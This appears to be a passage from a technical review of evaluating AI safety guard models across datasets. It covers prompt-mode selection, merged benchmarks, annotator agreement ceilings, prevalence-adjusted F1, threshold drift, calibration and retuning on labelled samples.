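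The published average of 90.0 is optimistic because it uses the test labels to pick the better mode for each test set. Someone deploying the guard on new traffic has no labels and has to pick one mode in advance. The other guards in the table each had a single setting, so they didn't have this advantage. Strict mode is better on five of the seven sets, so the whole gain over using it everywhere comes from switching to loose mode on ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation. A tester could justify that switch by reading the two datasets' guidelines beforehand, or by choosing the mode on a separate labelled sample and scoring the rest. With gaps this large between the modes, the result would probably still be close to 90. The published average is therefore misleading unless the person deploying the guard knows the target policy, in which case it is achievable.

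Calvi and colleagues average Qwen3Guard's two modes when they compare it with other guards. This avoids the selection problem, but nobody can run the guard in an averaged mode, so reporting both modes is more useful.

Qwen also trained the 4-billion-parameter model without the controversial label, and it scored 71.1 on ToxicChat, 70.2 on OpenAI Moderation and 86.1 on Aegis. With the label, the better mode on each set scored 80.9, 80.2 and 90.9. Qwen takes this as evidence that a guard with only two labels does worse when policies differ. But the averages over all seven sets are 85.8 without the label, 85.6 in strict mode and 85.1 in loose mode, so the label doesn't make the guard more accurate in either fixed mode. It helps only when the operator knows which policy applies and can choose the mode to match.

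The mode affects results much less on responses than on prompts. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the two modes differ by an average of 7.5 points on the seven prompt sets and 1.8 on the seven response sets. Qwen attributes this to dataset builders disagreeing about when to step in. Some follow a "trust-but-verify" approach and let a borderline prompt through, expecting the chat model to answer it safely. Others prefer "prevent-at-source" and block the prompt even if the answer might have been harmless. Qwen didn't test this hypothesis, but it fits the money-laundering example, where the annotator has to guess the intent behind the prompt but has much less to guess once there is a response.

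### The 2026 comparison on a merged benchmark

Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICLR, ran 14 guards on four merged datasets. They report that some widely used guards miss up to 75% of unsafe content. If that were true under each guard's own policy, it would be alarming. The merged benchmark has 79,331 items from very unequal sources:

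| Source | Unsafe items | Safe items | Basis of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealToxicityPrompts (text from the web) | 31,583 | 35,938 | Perspective API score above 0.5 |
| BeaverTails | 11,553 | 0 | Human annotators |
| StrongREJECT (requests that a chat model should refuse) | 154 | 0 | All unsafe by design |
| HarmBench | 103 | 0 | All unsafe by design |

RealToxicityPrompts supplies 73% of the unsafe items and all of the safe ones. Its labels come from Perspective, which scores each text on traits such as insult, profanity and threat, and not from people applying a written harm policy. Harsh and colleagues took the highest of seven scores, so a text with enough swearing counts as unsafe. They report eight categories, including profanity, which they created by subdividing the safety part of a risk framework from NIST, the US standards institute.

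The table below shows the results for five of the guards. The last column is calculated from the recall and accuracy in the paper. Qwen3Guard is in strict mode. gpt-oss-safeguard is an OpenAI model that takes a policy in its prompt.

| Guard model | Recall, all items | Recall, RealToxicityPrompts | Recall, BeaverTails | Recall, HarmBench | Safe items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-4B | 84% | 80% | 95% | 100% | 46% |
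| WildGuard-7B | 74% | 67% | 93% | 100% | 33% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 45% | 38% | 65% | 82% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 33% | 22% | 63% | 92% | 11% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 25% | 20% | 36% | 81% | 7% |

Llama Guard 4 missed two thirds of the unsafe items, and about 85% of the misses are from RealToxicityPrompts. Its policy has no category for profanity, and in Chua and colleagues' mapping only its defamation category corresponds to insults. It caught 12% of the profanity and 19% of the harassment, but 81% of the violence and 82% of the self-harm. It seems to miss content that its policy doesn't cover.

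Harsh and colleagues' threshold figures suggest that most of the unsafe RealToxicityPrompts items Llama Guard 4 misses are probably outside its policy. If it were missing them because their toxicity is subtle, it should do much better as Perspective's scores rise. It caught about 19% of the unsafe items scored between 0.5 and 0.6, which make up more than half of the total, and still only about 29% of those above 0.7. Qwen3Guard, whose policy names insults and offensive language, caught about 89% of the items above 0.7. Policy scope may not explain every miss, because Llama Guard 4 has categories for hate speech and sexual content but caught only 33% and 30% of those items. Perspective may be scoring milder text than those categories cover, but checking this would require annotators working under Llama Guard's policy.

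The BeaverTails misses are harder to excuse, and at least some of the 37% of items that Llama Guard 4 missed are likely to be real failures. Humans labeled the items, and those that Harsh and colleagues kept cover subjects in Llama Guard's policy, such as violence and self-harm. Their evaluation covers only prompts, while a BeaverTails label covers the question and the answer together, so a harmless question with a harmful answer would count as a miss if left unflagged. (Calvi and colleagues use BeaverTails only to test response classification.) But Qwen3Guard and WildGuard each flagged over 90% of the same items, so most of them probably look harmful without the answer.

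The 75% figure is for gpt-oss-safeguard. The model's own policy can't explain it, because Harsh and colleagues gave the model prompts describing their categories. The model did far better in other tests. It averaged an F1 of 81.65% in Chua and colleagues' test, with RabakBench's taxonomy as its policy, and it averaged 84.9% across text benchmarks in Calvi and colleagues' comparison. A recall of 36% on BeaverTails is hard to reconcile with those results. The cause may be the wording of the policy prompts or the amount of reasoning, which Calvi and colleagues set to high and Harsh and colleagues left at its default. I would treat the 75% as a finding about this set-up until someone reproduces it with other prompts.

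Ranking the guards by recall also rewards over-flagging, since a program that flagged everything would come first. Harsh and colleagues argue that missing harmful content is worse than flagging harmless content, which is reasonable for some products. But Qwen3Guard tops their table while flagging 46% of the safe items, and it ranks seventh by balanced accuracy. Its rank by recall also depends on its "controversial" label, which they counted as unsafe (strict mode). They report that counting it as safe (loose mode) cuts recall from 84.0% to 46.8% and moves Qwen3Guard from first to tenth. Its balanced accuracy hardly changes, at about 69% in strict mode and 70% in loose mode.

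Harsh and colleagues do show that the ranking of the leading guards changes little when the Perspective threshold moves anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. But every threshold uses Perspective's definition of toxicity, so the check can't detect a guard that follows a different one. A fairer table would give each guard's recall on the categories its policy covers, next to its recall on everything. The filtering also put Llama Guard 4 at a disadvantage. Harsh and colleagues dropped 132 HarmBench items about cybercrime and illegal activity because they count those as security risks, but Llama Guard 4 does cover non-violent crime.

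## Estimating how far annotator disagreement limits the score

A guard model's score on a target dataset depends partly on the quality of the dataset's labels. Two people who read the same harm policy still label some items differently, and a guard that applied the policy perfectly would lose points wherever an annotator made a mistake. Agreement between annotators gives an estimate of that loss, and so of the highest score a guard could reach. The estimate assumes that disagreements are random mistakes, but many disagreements in safety data aren't.

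### Measuring agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. With more than two annotators, it is usually averaged over all pairs. It can be misleadingly high when unsafe items are rare, because people who call nearly everything safe agree nearly all the time. Before the main annotation of ToxicChat, Lin and colleagues had four researchers label the same 720 prompts. They agreed on 96.11%, but only 7.22% of the prompts were toxic. Two people who each labeled a random 7.22% of the prompts toxic would agree on 86.6%.

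Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement. If *A* is the observed agreement and *C* is the agreement expected by chance, then kappa = (*A* − *C*) / (1 − *C*), so chance agreement gives 0 and perfect agreement gives 1. *C* depends on how often each of the two annotators uses each label. Fleiss' kappa works for any fixed number of annotators per item. It averages *A* over pairs of annotators and calculates *C* from the pooled share of each label. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It nearly equals Fleiss' kappa on a large set of yes/no labels, but it can also handle ordered scales and items with different numbers of annotators.

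If ToxicChat's 96.11% agreement is an average over pairs of annotators, it corresponds to a kappa of about 0.71. BeaverTails annotators agreed only 81.68% of the time, but about half of the items are unsafe, so chance agreement is much lower than in ToxicChat and kappa is about 0.63. The two datasets are therefore fairly close in kappa despite a 14-point gap in percentage agreement.

Kappa has the opposite weakness. If two annotators each mislabel 5% of items at random, their kappa is 0.81 when half the items are unsafe but 0.45 when only 5% are. Kappa is therefore hard to interpret without the prevalence of unsafe items.

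### What the main datasets report

Most of the datasets already introduced come with some annotator agreement figure. Two of the figures below are from *AEGIS* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2024), which describes the first Aegis dataset, and *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023).

| Dataset | Reported agreement | Annotators per item | Source of the final label |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix, test part | Fleiss' kappa 0.55 for harmful prompts, 0.50 for harmful responses, 0.72 for refusals | 3 | Majority vote, with a manual check where GPT-4 disagreed |
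| WildGuardMix, synthetic training data | GPT-4 matched the human vote on 92% (prompts), 82% (responses) and 95% (refusals) of 500 audited items | Humans labelled only the audit sample | GPT-4 |
| BeaverTails | 81.68% on safe or unsafe | 3.34 on average | Crowdworkers, with re-checks by a quality-control team |
| Aegis | About 74% | At least 3, from a team of 12 | Human annotators, with an audit of 10–15% |
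| ToxicChat | 96.11% on 720 trial prompts | 4 in the trial, then 2 | Annotators after discussion, or Perspective API for prompts it scored very low |
| XSTest (model responses) | 93.8–98.4%, Fleiss' kappa 0.89–0.97 | 2, from three of its authors | Discussion between the annotators |
| OpenAI Moderation | None | No figure | Annotators, with audits |

These figures don't all measure the same thing. XSTest's are the highest, but they measure agreement on whether a chat model's reply complied, partly refused or refused. Annotators didn't label the safety of the prompts, because Röttger and colleagues wrote each one to be clearly safe or clearly unsafe. Aegis has more than a dozen harm categories, and if its 74% counts agreement on the exact category, agreement on safe or unsafe would be higher. The smaller first release of BeaverTails had one annotator per item, so agreement can't be calculated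 for it.

Because undesired text was rare in OpenAI's traffic, Markov and colleagues didn't rely on percentage agreement in their audits. They treated the auditors' labels as correct and computed the annotators' F1 score in each category. They also looked for mislabelled training items by splitting the data in half, training a model on each half and scoring the other half with it. They flagged items where the model disagreed with the label and audited a random portion of them. If more than 30% of that portion was mislabelled, annotators relabelled all the flagged items. Qwen later used a similar split to create its "controversial" label, treating such conflicts as borderline content rather than possible mistakes.

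### From agreement to a ceiling

Suppose each annotator mislabels a fraction *e* of the items, independently of the other. With only two possible labels, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

*A* = (1 − *e*)² + *e*² = 1 − 2*e*(1 − *e*).

Solving for the error rate gives *e* = (1 − √(2*A* − 1)) / 2. Agreement of 90% means that each annotator errs on about 5.3% of items, so a perfect classifier would match one annotator's labels 94.7% of the time. If the label is a majority vote of three, it is wrong only when at least two annotators err. This happens with probability 3*e*² − 2*e*³, or about 0.8%, so a perfect classifier would score about 99.2%.

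The same calculation for the published figures gives the accuracies below. The agreement rate for WildGuardMix is calculated from its kappa of 0.55 and its 44% share of harmful prompts.

| Dataset | Agreement | Error rate per annotator | Ceiling against one annotator | Ceiling against a majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 74% | 15.4% | 84.6% | 93.6% |
| WildGuardMix, test prompts | about 78% | 12.7% | 87.3% | 95.6% |
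| BeaverTails | 81.7% | 10.2% | 89.8% | 97.1% |
| ToxicChat, trial | 96.1% | 2.0% | 98.0% | 99.9% |

Which column applies depends on whether the tester combines the annotations for each pair. BeaverTails (Ji et al.) lists each annotation as a separate entry, so some pairs appear as both safe and unsafe, and no classifier can be right on both entries. The ceiling is near 90% if the tester uses the entries as they stand, and about 97% if the tester first takes a majority vote for each pair.

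These ceilings are for accuracy, and the ceiling for F1 can be far lower. On ToxicChat's trial prompts, a perfect classifier scored against one annotator would have an accuracy of 98% but an F1 of about 84%, because toxic prompts are so rare that even a few annotator mistakes on harmless prompts lower F1 substantially. One annotator scored against another would get an F1 of only about 73%. An F1 in the 70s therefore doesn't prove that a guard is bad, even when annotators agree on 96% of prompts, because a careful human would do no better against a single annotator's labels. ToxicChat's final labels should be cleaner than one annotator's, since annotators discussed their conflicts and used GPT-4 to look for toxic prompts they had missed.

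Comparing scores with the ceiling can also show that label noise isn't the main problem. Qwen3Guard and WildGuard both have an F1 of about 89 on WildGuardMix's test prompts. Random labeling errors at the rate in the table would limit a perfect classifier to about 95, so they can explain at most about half of the missing 11 points. The true share is probably smaller, because Rao and colleagues removed items where no two annotators agreed and then inspected those where GPT-4 contradicted the annotators' vote.

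### When the disagreement is systematic

A majority vote removes random slips, but it can't remove a difference in values or in how people read the guidelines. An invented example shows how badly the formula can go wrong. Annotators all agree on 80% of the items. On the other 20%, seven in ten annotators would always say "unsafe" and three in ten would always say "safe", and nobody makes a careless mistake. Average agreement is 91.6%, so the formula gives a ceiling of 99.4% against a majority of three. The actual scores depend on whose view the classifier follows:

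| Labels come from | Classifier that follows the larger group | Classifier that follows the smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator | 94.0% | 86.0% |
| Majority of three | 95.7% | 84.3% |
| Majority of a very large panel | 100% | 80.0% |

Adding annotators raises one classifier's score and lowers the other's, although neither classifier has changed. It also makes the labels look less noisy, because a large enough panel will produce the same majority label every time. A guard trained on one group's labels and tested on the other's will lose up to 20 points here, and more annotation within either dataset would not show why.

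There is good evidence that such groups exist. Markov and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Waseem, in which feminist and anti-racist activists systematically disagreed with crowdworkers about hate speech. Agreement between the study's authors, amateurs and experts was 14%, mostly because annotators did not flag text that the authors had identified as hate speech. A majority vote among the crowdworkers would have hidden this disagreement.

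*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) introduces a dataset designed to measure such differences. In its main part, 123 people in the United States each rated the same 350 conversations, in which other people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. The researchers aimed to recruit equal numbers across three age groups and four racial or ethnic groups. Because everyone rated the same conversations, differences in the conversations can't explain differences between groups. Most annotation projects use three to five raters per conversation, too few to separate a group's view from one person's.

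Aroyo and colleagues dropped 19 of the 123 raters for poor work, for instance because they finished suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. This is a better test of carelessness than disagreement with the majority, which would also have removed people who held a less common view. Among the remaining 104, agreement within groups varied by race, but the ranking depended on the measure. Latine raters had significantly higher inter-rater reliability than other groups. White raters had a significantly higher share choosing the most popular answer, and multiracial raters had a significantly lower share. These results don't show whether the groups reached different verdicts, but they do show that one agreement figure for a whole dataset can hide a good deal of variation.

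The many ratings can also be used to estimate what a typical small panel would have decided. If 60% of the population considers a conversation unsafe, a random panel of three will label it safe by majority vote 35% of the time. A second dataset built with the same policy and care would therefore contradict the first on many such conversations.

Vague guidelines have a similar effect. Markov and colleagues found that imprecise instructions forced annotators to rely on their own judgement, and that the inconsistent labels interfered with the model's training. Concrete rules and narrower subcategories reduced the disagreement, but they only make annotators apply one policy more consistently. As with Young's new prompts, high agreement within the target dataset is therefore no evidence that a guard trained elsewhere will transfer to it.

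Labels from a single model look perfectly consistent, so the formula can't be used to estimate their error. GPT-4 probably repeats its mistakes across WildGuardMix's training data, so a guard can learn them as if they were part of the policy. The manual check of the test data may raise such a guard's score, since any label changed in that check moved towards GPT-4's verdict.

### Careless errors, ambiguous items and different guidelines

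In *A Multi-Perspective Benchmark and Moderation Model for Evaluating Safety and Adversarial Robustness*, Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues (2026) merged 13 datasets into a benchmark called GuardEval. Some of the examples they print have questionable labels, for quite different reasons.

Some labels are careless errors. For example, a response that explains how to make a shotgun from metal pipe has the category "Sexual". The unsafe verdict is right, but a person or a mapping step assigned the wrong category, and relabelling would fix it.

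Two ambiguous prompts from the same Nvidia dataset are both categorized as "Needs Caution". One asks for links to support the idea that vaccines cause autism and is labeled safe. The other asks for a dictionary of terms related to domestic violence in Paris and is labeled unsafe. Many annotators would reverse both labels, and adding more annotators would only measure the disagreement more precisely.

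Labels can differ because datasets follow different guidelines. For example, a BeaverTails prompt asking for Jeff Bezos's home address is labeled safe. BeaverTails labels each prompt and response as a pair, and the original response may well have declined to give the address, so the label could be correct for the pair but wrong for the prompt.

The Aegis test set has 639 unsafe items, 412 safe ones and 148 ambiguous ones that annotators marked "Needs Caution". If the tester counts the ambiguous items as unsafe and a guard calls them all safe, the guard's F1 is only 90% even if it gets every other item right. The F1 is the same if the tester counts them as safe and the guard calls them all unsafe. Ghosh and colleagues trained two versions of Llama Guard on the same data, one with the ambiguous items as unsafe and one with them as safe. The first had an F1 of 0.85 on Aegis and 0.68 on OpenAI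 Moderation, and the second had 0.76 and 0.77. Their AUPRC was 0.941 for both on Aegis, and 0.844 and 0.847 on OpenAI Moderation. How the ambiguous items were labeled barely changed how the guards ranked texts, but it moved the point at which they called a text unsafe.

Some benchmark builders remove disputed items instead. GuardEval kept a conflicting or highly ambiguous item only if two of three verdicts matched: the original label, OpenAI's moderation tool and Llama Guard. Two of the three votes therefore came from systems that Machlovi and colleagues later tested, though most labels came straight from the source datasets. Removing disputed items leaves a test set with fewer ambiguous requests than a guard will see in use. It can also discard a lot of data. The three models that relabelled GuardZoo, for example, disagreed on 38% of its items.

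### Re-annotating a sample

A tester can estimate all this for a target dataset with a few hundred new labels, even if its builders published no agreement figure.

1. Draw a random sample from each class, for example 200 items labelled unsafe and 200 labelled safe. A plain random sample of 200 from ToxicChat would contain about 14 toxic prompts. With 200 items in a class and agreement near 90%, the margin of error is about 4 points.
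2. Give the items to three new annotators with the target dataset's own guidelines, and hide the published labels. Include an "unsure" option, as Rao and colleagues did, and ask for a confidence rating, as Ji and colleagues did. Keep every individual vote.
3. Score each annotator against the published labels as if they were a classifier, with the same metric as the guard and with the two classes weighted back to the dataset's real prevalence. Report the human scores beside the guard's score on the same items.
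4. Score the guard separately on the items where the panel confirmed the published label, where it split, and where it unanimously contradicted the label.

With invented numbers, the last step might produce this:

| New panel's verdict | Items | Guard matches the published label |
|---|---|---|
| All three confirm the label | 300 | 273 (91%) |
| The panel splits | 64 | 39 (61%) |
| All three contradict the label | 36 | 8 (22%) |
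| Total | 400 | 320 (80%) |

The guard appears to make 80 errors. On 27, the new annotators agree with the published label, and those are the ones to study first. On another 28, all the new annotators agree with the guard, so the published label is probably wrong. The remaining 25 are on items the annotators disagree on, where a different threshold or a clearer policy may help more than extra training.

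A unanimous panel can still be wrong about the published label. Its members may share a background that the original annotators didn't, or the original team may have followed unpublished instructions. It is worth checking those 36 items against the written guidelines before correcting any labels. Shared background also matters when choosing the panel. Three colleagues from one office will probably disagree less often than three strangers, which would make the disputed group look smaller than it is for the people who will use the product.

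## Setting the threshold and correcting for the share of harmful items

A guard model's F1 can fall on a new dataset just because a smaller share of the items is unsafe. Another common cause is a threshold that suits one dataset's scores but not the other's. A tester should check both before blaming a low score on the guard's training, since correcting for them takes some arithmetic and a few hundred labels.

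### How precision and F1 follow prevalence

Write *p* for the prevalence, *R* for recall and *F* for the false positive rate. The guard correctly flags a share *pR* of all items and wrongly flags a share (1 − *p*)*F*, so

precision = *pR* / (*pR* + (1 − *p*)*F*).

Combining this with recall gives F1 = 2*pR* / (*p*(1 + *R*) + (1 − *p*)*F*). The table shows one guard, with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate, at four prevalences.

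| Prevalence | Found in | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | A balanced benchmark | 95% | 92% |
| 31% | OpenAI Moderation | 89% | 89% |
| 7% | ToxicChat | 58% | 70% |
| 3.4% | Random sample of OpenAI's 2022 traffic | 39% | 54% |

In terms of odds, the formula says that the odds that a flagged item is unsafe equal the odds of drawing an unsafe item, *p* / (1 − *p*), times *R* / *F*, which is 18 for this guard. On a balanced set, the odds that a flagged item is unsafe are therefore 18 to 1. At 7% prevalence, the odds of drawing an unsafe item are 7 to 93, and multiplying by 18 raises them only to 126 to 93, so a guard that looks excellent on a balanced benchmark can still give reviewers many false alarms. To get back to 95% precision without losing recall, the false positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.4%.

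When a paper reports precision, recall (*R*) and prevalence (*p*) but not the false positive rate, a tester can calculate that rate as *pR*(1 − precision) / ((1 − *p*) × precision). The tester can then recompute F1 at any prevalence, which allows a fair comparison between datasets.

### Metrics that ignore prevalence

Recall, the false positive rate, balanced accuracy and AUC don't change with prevalence, provided that the mix of items within each class stays the same. If the target dataset's unsafe prompts are blunter than the source's, recall will rise at any prevalence.

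Recall does not measure false alarms, and the false positive rate does not measure misses. A false positive rate can also look small when the number of false alarms is large. In a million messages with 3.4% unsafe, the guard in the table would catch 30,600 unsafe messages and wrongly flag 48,300 harmless ones. Balanced accuracy weighs the two rates equally, regardless of prevalence. A guard with a recall of 99% and a false positive rate of 14% has the same balanced accuracy as the guard in the table, 92.5%, but at 7% prevalence its F1 is 51%, compared with 70% for the guard in the table.

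AUC doesn't show whether a threshold is misplaced, since it depends only on how the guard ranks items. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) report an extreme example in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*. They tested guards on OmniCompliance, a collection of cases in which someone keeps or breaks a written rule on a subject such as data protection. They removed the field that stated the outcome, then scored each guard at its own threshold and at one tuned on ten labelled pairs of cases.

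| Model | AUC | F1, own threshold | F1, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 0.908 | 0.158 | 0.804 |
| General 8B model as judge | 0.901 | 0.831 | 0.817 |
| WildGuard-7B | 0.875 | 0.124 | 0.715 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.749 | 0.265 | 0.580 |

Qwen3Guard and the general model rank the cases about equally well, but Qwen3Guard is nearly useless at its own threshold, while the general model is good at its own. Qwen3Guard was trained to flag harmful chat, so it probably gave breaches of a data retention rule low scores that were still a little higher than those for lawful conduct. The retuned F1 scores look better than they are. If half the cases are violations, as the pairing suggests, flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.667, which is above Llama Guard's retuned score and not far below WildGuard's. The general model did slightly worse after retuning, which can happen when an already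 good threshold is changed to fit only ten pairs.

AUC also averages over false positive rates that no operator would accept. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested four detectors that look for jailbreaks in a chat model's internal activations. One of them, MTK, had an average AUC of 0.962 over 12 families of jailbreaks on Llama 3. It caught 74% of the jailbreaks on average with its threshold set for 5% false positives, and 17% with the threshold set for 1%. At the 1% setting, none of the four detectors averaged more than 42% on any of the four chat models tested.

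### Probes trained on WildGuardMix

In *Beyond Linear Probes*, Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) ran a cross-dataset test that shows these effects clearly. A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations instead of the text. The team trained three kinds on WildGuardMix, using activations from Google's Gemma 3 27B: a linear probe, a small neural network, and a polynomial classifier that also uses products of activations. On the WildGuardMix test set, the linear probe had an F1 score of 86.9, the neural network 87.8 and the polynomial classifier 88.5. The team then tested the probes on three other datasets with the same threshold of 0.5.

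One of these was a set of 200 HarmBench prompts, on which recall was 99% or higher. Precision is uninformative there because all the prompts are harmful. The table covers the other two. Its last column is not in the paper. It gives the F1 each probe would get if 44% of the prompts were harmful, as in WildGuardMix's test set, based on the published recall and false positive rate.

| Test set | Probe | Precision | Recall | False positive rate | F1 | F1 at 44% prevalence |
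|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | Linear | 32.8 | 78.7 | 12.5 | 46.3 | 80.9 |
| ToxicChat | Neural network | 39.0 | 82.8 | 10.1 | 53.0 | 84.7 |
| ToxicChat | Polynomial | 44.4 | 82.2 | 8.0 | 57.7 | 85.5 |
| OpenAI Moderation | Linear | 54.1 | 85.4 | 32.6 | 66.3 | 75.3 |
| OpenAI Moderation | Neural network | 54.0 | 89.7 | 34.5 | 67.4 | 76.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation | Polynomial | 56.0 | 90.0 | 32.0 | 69.0 | 78.1 |

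The polynomial probe's transfer gap on ToxicChat is 31 points, and about 28 of them disappear once prevalence is equal. On OpenAI Moderation the gap is 19.5 points, and only 9 disappear. The probes therefore transfer worse to OpenAI Moderation, where they flag about a third of the harmless texts, even though raw F1 makes ToxicChat look worse. Low prevalence also exaggerates the differences between probes. The polynomial probe leads the linear one by 11 points on ToxicChat as published, but by fewer than 5 at 44% prevalence.

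Oldfield and colleagues attribute the low precision mainly to different rules about what counts as harmful. They print some items that their probes flagged but the datasets label harmless, such as a request for bikini wallpapers and one for a love story in which the girl dies. These are real disagreements, but the examples are hand-picked, and the explanation is mostly unnecessary for ToxicChat because a probe with these error rates would have low precision on any set with 7% harmful prompts. Different rules are a much better explanation for the 32% false positive rate on OpenAI Moderation, though harder inputs or a badly placed threshold could also contribute.

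### Why a threshold lands at a different operating point

Operators care about the recall and false positive rate that a threshold produces, which together are called the operating point. The same threshold can produce a different operating point on another dataset, because both rates depend on how the scores are distributed. If the target's harmless texts resemble unsafe training items more closely than the source's harmless texts did, they score higher and more of them cross the threshold.

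The mix of the training data matters as well. A classifier trained to output probabilities learns how common unsafe items were in training and builds that into every score. If prevalence is the only thing that changes, Bayes' rule gives the correction:

target odds = source odds × [*p*_T / (1 − *p*_T)] / [*p*_S / (1 − *p*_S)].

About 51% of the prompts in WildGuardMix's training set are harmful. Toxic prompts are much rarer in ToxicChat, so when a well-calibrated classifier trained on WildGuardMix gives a ToxicChat prompt a score of 0.5, the chance that the prompt is toxic is only about 7%. The score has to reach about 0.93 for that chance to be 50%. Qwen used a version of this effect when it varied the share of safe training examples to find the borderline texts that its strict and loose modes classify differently.

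Some moderation services return one score per harm category, and Inan and colleagues combined these by taking the highest. Each added category gives a harmless text another chance to exceed the threshold. If 11 categories each wrongly flag 1% of harmless texts, the combined rate could reach 10.5% if the errors were independent. They usually aren't, so the combined rate would be lower, but a threshold chosen for one category will still be too low for the highest score across all of them.

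Tehabsim and colleagues set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of harmless prompts, using 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions. They then measured false positive rates on harmless prompts from ToxicChat and WildChat, which both come from real chatbot users. On ToxicChat, MTK's rate was between 12% and 27%, depending on the chat model. On WildChat, the rate exceeded 5% for 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and chat model, which included a simple detector of unusual text as the fifth detector. With only 200 prompts to set the threshold, a rate of up to about 9% could be chance, but most combinations were above that. Thresholds carried over better between ToxicChat and WildChat, in both directions.

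A small part of the drift may be specific to this set-up, because MTK and one of the other detectors also used Dolly prompts as their examples of harmless text. That would lower Dolly's scores and therefore the threshold. But the remaining detectors drifted too, so curated instructions are probably a poor substitute for what people type into a chatbot.

### Calibration of guard models

A guard is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, which is 0 for a perfectly calibrated guard. To compute it, the tester sorts the verdicts into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of verdicts in each bin.

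*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured how well confidence matched accuracy for nine guards on 12 public benchmarks. Several guards gave most of their verdicts with confidence above 90%, far more than their accuracy justified. WildGuard had the lowest average calibration error on prompts, 14.4%, but its error was 4.4% on SimpleSafetyTests and 33.8% on OpenAI Moderation. An operator therefore can't assume that WildGuard's confidence is reliable on one dataset because it was reliable on another.

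Liu and colleagues also tried three corrections that need no retraining. One of them, temperature scaling, divides the guard's log-odds by a constant chosen on labelled data, which pulls extreme scores towards the middle. They chose the constant on XSTest and reused it elsewhere, and the average error on prompts barely moved for most guards (from 14.4% to 14.0% for WildGuard). Even when temperature scaling works, it can't repair a misplaced threshold of 0.5, because log-odds of zero are still zero after the division and every verdict at that threshold stays the same.

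Contextual calibration scores a blank input, treats any preference for one label as bias, and removes that bias from every other score. WildGuard gives a single space a 99.5% probability of being safe, so the correction pushes all its scores towards "unsafe". Its error fell to almost zero on the two benchmarks that contain only harmful prompts, but rose from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI Moderation. The effect on Llama Guard 3 was similar but milder. Its average error fell slightly, but its error rose on OpenAI Moderation and ToxicChat, the two sets where harmless items are most common. An average over benchmarks full of harmful prompts therefore does not reliably show which correction will help on real traffic.

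Batch calibration estimates the bias from the average score on unlabelled target items. This goes wrong when the classes are unbalanced, because a high average may mean only that most items are harmful. Batch calibration roughly tripled Llama Guard 3's error on the two all-harmful sets. Liu and colleagues suspected that such shifts in label proportions caused the method's weak results.

More recent guards do better on familiar tests but not on new formats. *UniGuard* reports calibration errors of 2 to 9 points for the smallest Qwen3Guard on eight ordinary prompt and response tests, and 40 to 49 points on three tests with records of AI agents' actions or written policies to apply. UniGuard fine-tunes that guard on the same safety case in several formats, such as a prompt, a conversation and an agent's log. The training penalises high confidence in one format when the model gives the correct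 label a low probability in the others. This reduced the errors on the three tests to between 6 and 10 points, compared with 12 to 22 when temperature scaling replaced the penalty. F1 was nearly the same either way, so the benefit is a better indication of which verdicts to trust, for instance when an operator sends uncertain cases to a human reviewer.

A low calibration error doesn't prove that a guard is useful. On a set with 7% toxic prompts, a program that calls everything safe with 93% confidence has an error of zero.

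### Retuning on a labelled sample

A cross-dataset test should report three results, in this order.

1. **The score at the source threshold.** This is either the guard's default or a threshold that the tester chose on source data. It is what an operator gets by installing the guard without collecting any labels.
2. **The score at a retuned threshold.** The tester splits the target dataset into a tuning part and a test part, with near-duplicates kept together, and chooses the threshold on the tuning part alone. Choosing it on the test items would flatter the guard, as happened with Qwen3Guard's published average.
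3. **Recall at an equal false positive rate.** Every guard in the comparison gets a threshold that produces the same false positive rate on the tuning part, and the tester reports the recall and the actual false positive rate on the test part.

An invented example with 7% prevalence shows why the third result matters:

| | Recall | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard A, source threshold | 90% | 20% | 40% |
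| Guard B, source threshold | 70% | 4% | 63% |
| Guard A, retuned to 5% | 74% | 5% | 62% |
| Guard B, retuned to 5% | 73% | 5% | 61% |

The two guards are practically tied at equal false positive rates. B seems far better at their source thresholds only because of where their developers set those thresholds. B is still the better choice for someone who can't label any data.

Setting a threshold for a target false positive rate requires only harmless items. For a 5% rate, the tester sorts their scores and puts the threshold just below the highest 5%. With 200 items, ten scores lie above the threshold at a 5% rate but only two at a 1% rate, so a 1% target needs at least 1,000 harmless items. An operator with plenty of traffic but few labels can use unlabelled messages instead. If a threshold flags 5% of all traffic and 3.4% of the traffic is unsafe, the false positive rate is at most 5.2%,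 whatever the recall.

Choosing the threshold that gives the best F1 is riskier because it requires unsafe items too, and the tuning part must have the same share of them as the real target. If unsafe items are rarer in the target, a tuning part with equal numbers of each class understates how much false alarms lower precision, and the resulting threshold will be too low.

Retuning usually lowers recall. When Tehabsim and colleagues set their thresholds on ToxicChat instead of Dolly, the average share of jailbreaks that MTK caught fell from 97% to 57% on Llama 2 and from 93% to 74% on Llama 3. The higher figures came from a detector that flagged far more than the intended 5% of harmless prompts. For one jailbreak family on Llama 2, MTK's recall was 11% at a false positive rate of 5.4% and 100% at 7.6%. Two guards whose actual false positive rates differ this little can therefore look completely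 different, so a tester should publish recall over a range of rates, not at a single one.

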